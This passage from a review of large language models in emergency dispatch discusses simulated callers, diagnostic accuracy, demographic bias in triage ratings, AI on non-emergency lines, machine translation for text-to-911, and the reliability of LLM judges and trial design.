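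The simulated calls were easier than real ones in at least one way. The caller and call-taker drew on the same transcripts and medical reference material, so the caller probably described symptoms in ways the protocols anticipated. The results show that a prompted model can follow a protocol when the caller is another model, but they are not evidence about real callers.

The researchers also didn't compare the system with human call-takers or with a simpler prompt, so we can't tell how much the retrieved protocols helped. In the failed calls they examined, the AI call-taker sometimes asked too many questions at once or settled on the wrong complaint too early. Answering too early was also a main cause of the performance losses that Laban and Hayashi found when users gave models their facts in pieces.

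### Sim911: a model plays the caller

In *Sim911*, Chen, Chason and colleagues (2024) had the model play only the caller, while human trainees answered. They built the system with Nashville's emergency centre, using 11,841 recorded calls. An instructor chooses the incident and the type of caller. The software then retrieves similar past calls, real local addresses and a map, and adds them to GPT-4o's prompt. Other programs check that each reply has the right format, fits the chosen incident and contains an address that exists. If a reply fails, the model tries again, up to three times.

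The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. Few studies in emergency work have tested a full role prompt this way.

| Version | Address could be located (%) | Reply fits the incident (%) | Accuracy on caller's age group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.2 | 98.4 | 83.1 |
| Without retrieval | 61.5 | 96.4 | 64.6 |
| Without few-shot examples | 98.1 | 98.1 | 62.9 |
| Without checks | 89.1 | 89.5 | 78.7 |
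| GPT-4o without any of these parts | 61.0 | 81.6 | 59.1 |

Retrieval supplied the local facts, and without it the share of usable addresses fell almost to the level of plain GPT-4o. Removing the examples barely affected the addresses but made the callers much less recognisable as, say, children or adults. The second column is less reliable, because the researchers measured it with the same checking program that filtered the replies.

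The paper's figure of 90 per cent comes from a survey of ten people at the centre, nine of whom considered the simulator at least as good as training led by people. With so few respondents, the true share could be as low as about 56 per cent. Six of the ten were training officers and only two were trainees. The simulator's average score for helpfulness was 4.89 out of 5, but "neutral" was 2 on the scale, which left three favourable options and one unfavourable one.

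By the time of the paper, the simulator had run for 26.55 hours across four training classes. Chen and colleagues estimate that one class of 12 normally takes at least 84 hours of experienced dispatchers' time, so the simulator had replaced only a small part of this work. The survey measured opinions. A better test would compare how well trainees with and without simulator practice handled their first real calls.

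### ChatGPT's diagnoses from ambulance records

Miller, Franc and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Predict the Diagnosis*, tested ChatGPT-4 on written records instead of simulated calls. They gave it 104 patient care reports by paramedic students and asked for the most likely diagnosis in each case. An experienced paramedic had listed three possible diagnoses for each patient, and ChatGPT's answer counted as correct if it matched any of them.

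ChatGPT's diagnosis matched the paramedic's in 78 of 104 cases, or 75 per cent. Two emergency physicians reviewed the other 26 and preferred the paramedic's diagnosis in only six, so the 75 per cent may understate ChatGPT's accuracy. But the physicians reviewed only disagreements, so they could not have caught cases where both diagnoses were wrong.

Miller and colleagues found one patient, or about 1 per cent of those studied, for whom a dispatch decision based on ChatGPT's diagnosis could have been dangerous. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 5 per cent. When the physicians preferred the paramedic's diagnosis, ChatGPT's was usually more serious, which would tend to cause over-triage.

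The study used patient care reports, which ambulance crews write after examining the patient. Its title refers to ambulance dispatch, but a dispatcher never has such a report, which contains observations that a frightened relative on the phone could not provide. The test therefore left out the hardest part of the call-taker's job, getting the information.

### The same incident with different people

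A dispatcher should treat the same incident the same way, whoever is involved. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 11 models do this. Their prompt contained a role statement, a task, definitions of five priority levels, an output format and an instruction to base the rating only on the incident.

Each of 15 calls came in two versions that differed in one detail. In some pairs, only one version mentioned Islamic dress, a Muslim name or a Black suspect. In others, a person was a woman in one version and a man in the other. Each model rated each version on a scale from 1 to 5, 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese, for 19,800 ratings in all. The researchers measured bias as the difference between the two versions' average ratings.

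The detail changed the ratings by an average of only 0.015 levels in six calls about violence in progress, but by 0.207 levels in the nine more ambiguous calls. Some individual effects were much larger. When a caller reported a man standing near a monument with a backpack, mentioning his religious appearance lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's English rating by 1.67 levels. When a caller reported that a man had left a backpack at a subway station, the same kind of detail raised the models' average English rating by 0.39 levels. So the bias did not always follow a stereotype, and the instruction to consider only the incident did not prevent it.

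The study's significance tests probably make these results look more certain than they are. The 30 repeats used only ten different greetings and closings, three times each, at temperature 0, so many of the ratings were near-duplicates.

Guey and colleagues designed a call about an office hostage-taking to deserve the top triage level, but they report that the models gave the violent calls the level below it. By the researchers' standard, the models seem to have treated everyone equally but rated the hostage call too low.

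### AI in emergency centres in 2026

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42 per cent of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on answers from 740 emergency communications professionals. The figure includes both centres that rely on AI every day and centres that are only considering it. Respondents favoured starting with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

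Most of the AI call-takers in recent news reports work on non-emergency lines. WTAQ's *Brown County Public Safety Communications Launches AVA Virtual Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) describes one that went live in Wisconsin in October 2026, on a line that received about 160,000 calls in 2025. The same month, *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reported that an AI agent, Ashley, would answer the Boulder police's non-emergency line.

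The Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance* reports that AI rarely answers 911 calls directly. New Orleans is an exception, and TechSpot reports that its tool for duplicate crash reports has been in use for about two years. One commenter asked what would happen if an AI answered a call from someone in danger who had to pretend to order a pizza. The New Orleans tool should pass such a call to a person, because it doesn't concern the crash, but a centre should test any AI call-taker with coded requests for help.

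Other systems assist human call-takers or check their work. In Sumter County, Florida, software transcribes and summarises every 911 call and flags phrases such as "cardiac arrest". According to CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, a similar system in Hamilton County, Tennessee, alerts supervisors to critical calls. The daughter in the example would probably not trigger an alert for "cardiac arrest", because she says only that her father has collapsed and is breathing oddly.

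Buono (2026) reported that Long Beach, California, planned to have AI review recorded calls. National standards call for reviewing at least 2 per cent of calls, or about 12,000 of the city's 600,000 a year. The AI tool can review all of them, but if it misjudged 5 per cent, it would produce 30,000 mistaken reviews a year.

Published results are mostly call counts, such as the 35,000 calls that CBS News reported for Lake County, or vendors' estimates. Aurelian, which makes Brown County's assistant, says that 64 per cent of calls to dispatch centres are not emergencies and that AI can handle 70 per cent of those without human help. Together, these figures would mean that AI could handle about 45 per cent of all calls, but they don't measure how many callers got the right help.

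Aurelian's chief executive also described a power outage during which about 600 people called a non-emergency line within two hours. One of them depended on a medical device that had stopped working, and the AI transferred that caller to a 911 operator. The transfer was correct, but we can't tell from one success how often the system misses similar callers.

### A text-to-911 service in 55 languages

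*LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes an emergency centre in Ohio that had no measurements of the quality of its automatic translation system. The centre had added the system to its text-to-911 service, with advertised support for 55 languages. Two of the researchers visited in September 2025 with colleagues who spoke Arabic and Nepali, and both colleagues had trouble with the service in their own languages.

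The system was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety that people rarely use in text messages. It could read Nepali only in the Devanagari script. Most Nepali speakers in the area belong to a Bhutanese-Nepali community that almost always texts in Latin letters, and the Nepali tester wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. Messages in non-Latin scripts worked only on AT&T's network.

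The software company had given the centre no data on translation quality. No human translator checked the messages as they came in or afterwards. The person texting didn't know that a machine was translating and couldn't see the translation or which language the system had detected. The dispatcher could see the translation but usually didn't know the original language well enough to notice a mistake.

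Court and colleagues recommend showing the translation to both people, because the texter may know enough English to notice an error. They also want companies to report accuracy for each language under realistic emergency conditions.

The visit was a demonstration with two languages, so it provides no error rate. The researchers also could not find out exactly which model the service used. The service is a translation tool, not a prompted operator, but a prompted operator could fail in the same way if its developers tested it only on well-written English. The centre already had human interpreters for voice calls, so it should compare the tool with them as well as with having no translation.

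### How reliable are the graders?

The physicians who rated DispatchMAS agreed well by Gwet's AC1, a statistic that adjusts agreement for chance. Li and colleagues report values above 0.70 for every question on the 20 calls that all four physicians rated. But when nearly all the answers are "yes", AC1 can be high even if the raters never identify the same failures.

If A is the share of calls on which two raters agree and E is the agreement expected by chance, then

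AC1 = (A − E) / (1 − E)

For a yes-or-no question, E = 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "yes" answers. Suppose two physicians each mark a different one of the 20 calls as a failure. They agree on the other 18, so A is 0.90. Since q is 0.95, E is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89. Cohen's kappa, a more common statistic that estimates chance agreement differently, would be −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

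Kappa has its own problems when nearly all the answers are the same, so AC1 was a reasonable choice. But a high AC1 doesn't show that the physicians would agree on which calls the system handled badly. Over the whole study, their answers differed significantly on whether the system had contacted the right services, the question that produced the 94 per cent figure. They also differed on whether the system's questions were relevant, mainly because one physician gave consistently lower ratings than another. The physicians didn't all rate the same calls, which may explain some of these differences.

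LLM judges can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, at least on general questions. In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced MT-Bench and asked GPT-4 and human experts which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85 per cent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81 per cent.

Agreement on general questions may not carry over to emergency calls, where failures are rare. If physicians approve 94 per cent of calls, a judge that approves every call agrees with them 94 per cent of the time and detects no failures. A centre should therefore take the calls that people marked as failures and measure how many the judge also marks. That requires a test set with plenty of failed calls, some of which the centre may have to write itself.

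Judges may also favour text from their own model or its relatives. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4's answers won about 10 per cent more often when GPT-4 judged them than when people did, and Claude v1's won about 25 per cent more often when Claude v1 was the judge. Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to be sure of the cause. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found stronger evidence in 2024 by fine-tuning models to recognise their own text. The better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own text.

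Ge and colleagues had one certified emergency medical professional review a sample of their computer-written conversations between ambulance crews, patients and bystanders, covering 43 diagnoses. Two LLM judges scored the full set of more than 4,000. The judges received the competing versions in random order, because a judge may favour whichever comes first. One judge was a Llama model and the other was from the Qwen3 family, which had also written the conversations for the competing methods. Using judges from two families makes it easier to detect whether a judge favours text from its own family. But with only one human reviewer, the study can't show how much experts would disagree.

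In a test like DispatchMAS, a developer could easily use the same model as caller, call-taker and judge. If that model didn't treat gasping as a danger sign, the caller might never mention it, the call-taker might never ask about it, and the judge might still give the call full marks.

### From simulated calls to live ones

Real callers have problems that simulated callers may not have. *Supporting Callers' Needs in Crisis* (Zhang, Bhadani and colleagues, 2026) used interviews, workshops and a survey of 253 people who had called 911 about medical emergencies. It found that callers had trouble giving a precise location, faced language barriers and struggled to supply someone else's medical history. About 84 per cent of the people surveyed had a university degree and nearly all spoke fluent English, so the survey probably understates the language problems.

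Human role-play is more realistic than a conversation between two models, but although actors can imitate panic, they know that nobody will die if they give the wrong house number. Ge and colleagues tested their diagnosis models on 60 conversations that they call "real-world", although their own comparison of datasets lists the sources as role-play.

Old records come from real patients, but they reflect what people did at the time. If the original call-taker never asked about breathing, the record can't show what the daughter would have answered. Records written later may contain too much information, as with the ambulance reports and hospital discharge notes in the August 2026 triage benchmark. Records of treated patients also leave out callers who never received an ambulance, some of whom may have needed one.

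A centre could close part of this gap with a silent trial, in which a human handles each live call as usual while the model receives the same words and records what it would have done. This would test the model on real speech, noise and confusion without adding risk for callers. But it wouldn't show how callers respond to the model's own questions, so the centre would eventually need a supervised trial in which the model speaks and a person can take over at once.

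Researchers do not appear to have published a live trial of a prompted model handling 911 calls from start to finish. Non-emergency lines would be safer to try first, since the main danger there is that the model misses a hidden emergency. Reviewers would have to check the calls the model kept, which would include any missed emergencies, as well as those it passed on.

Such a trial would need many calls. If a model misses none of n hidden emergencies, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would therefore take about 300 hidden emergencies with no misses. If one non-emergency call in 200 hides an emergency, that would require about 60,000 calls, or four and a half months on a line as busy as Brown County's. On the same assumption, Lake County's 35,000 calls would include about 175 hidden emergencies. Even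 if the AI had detected every one, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1.7 per cent.
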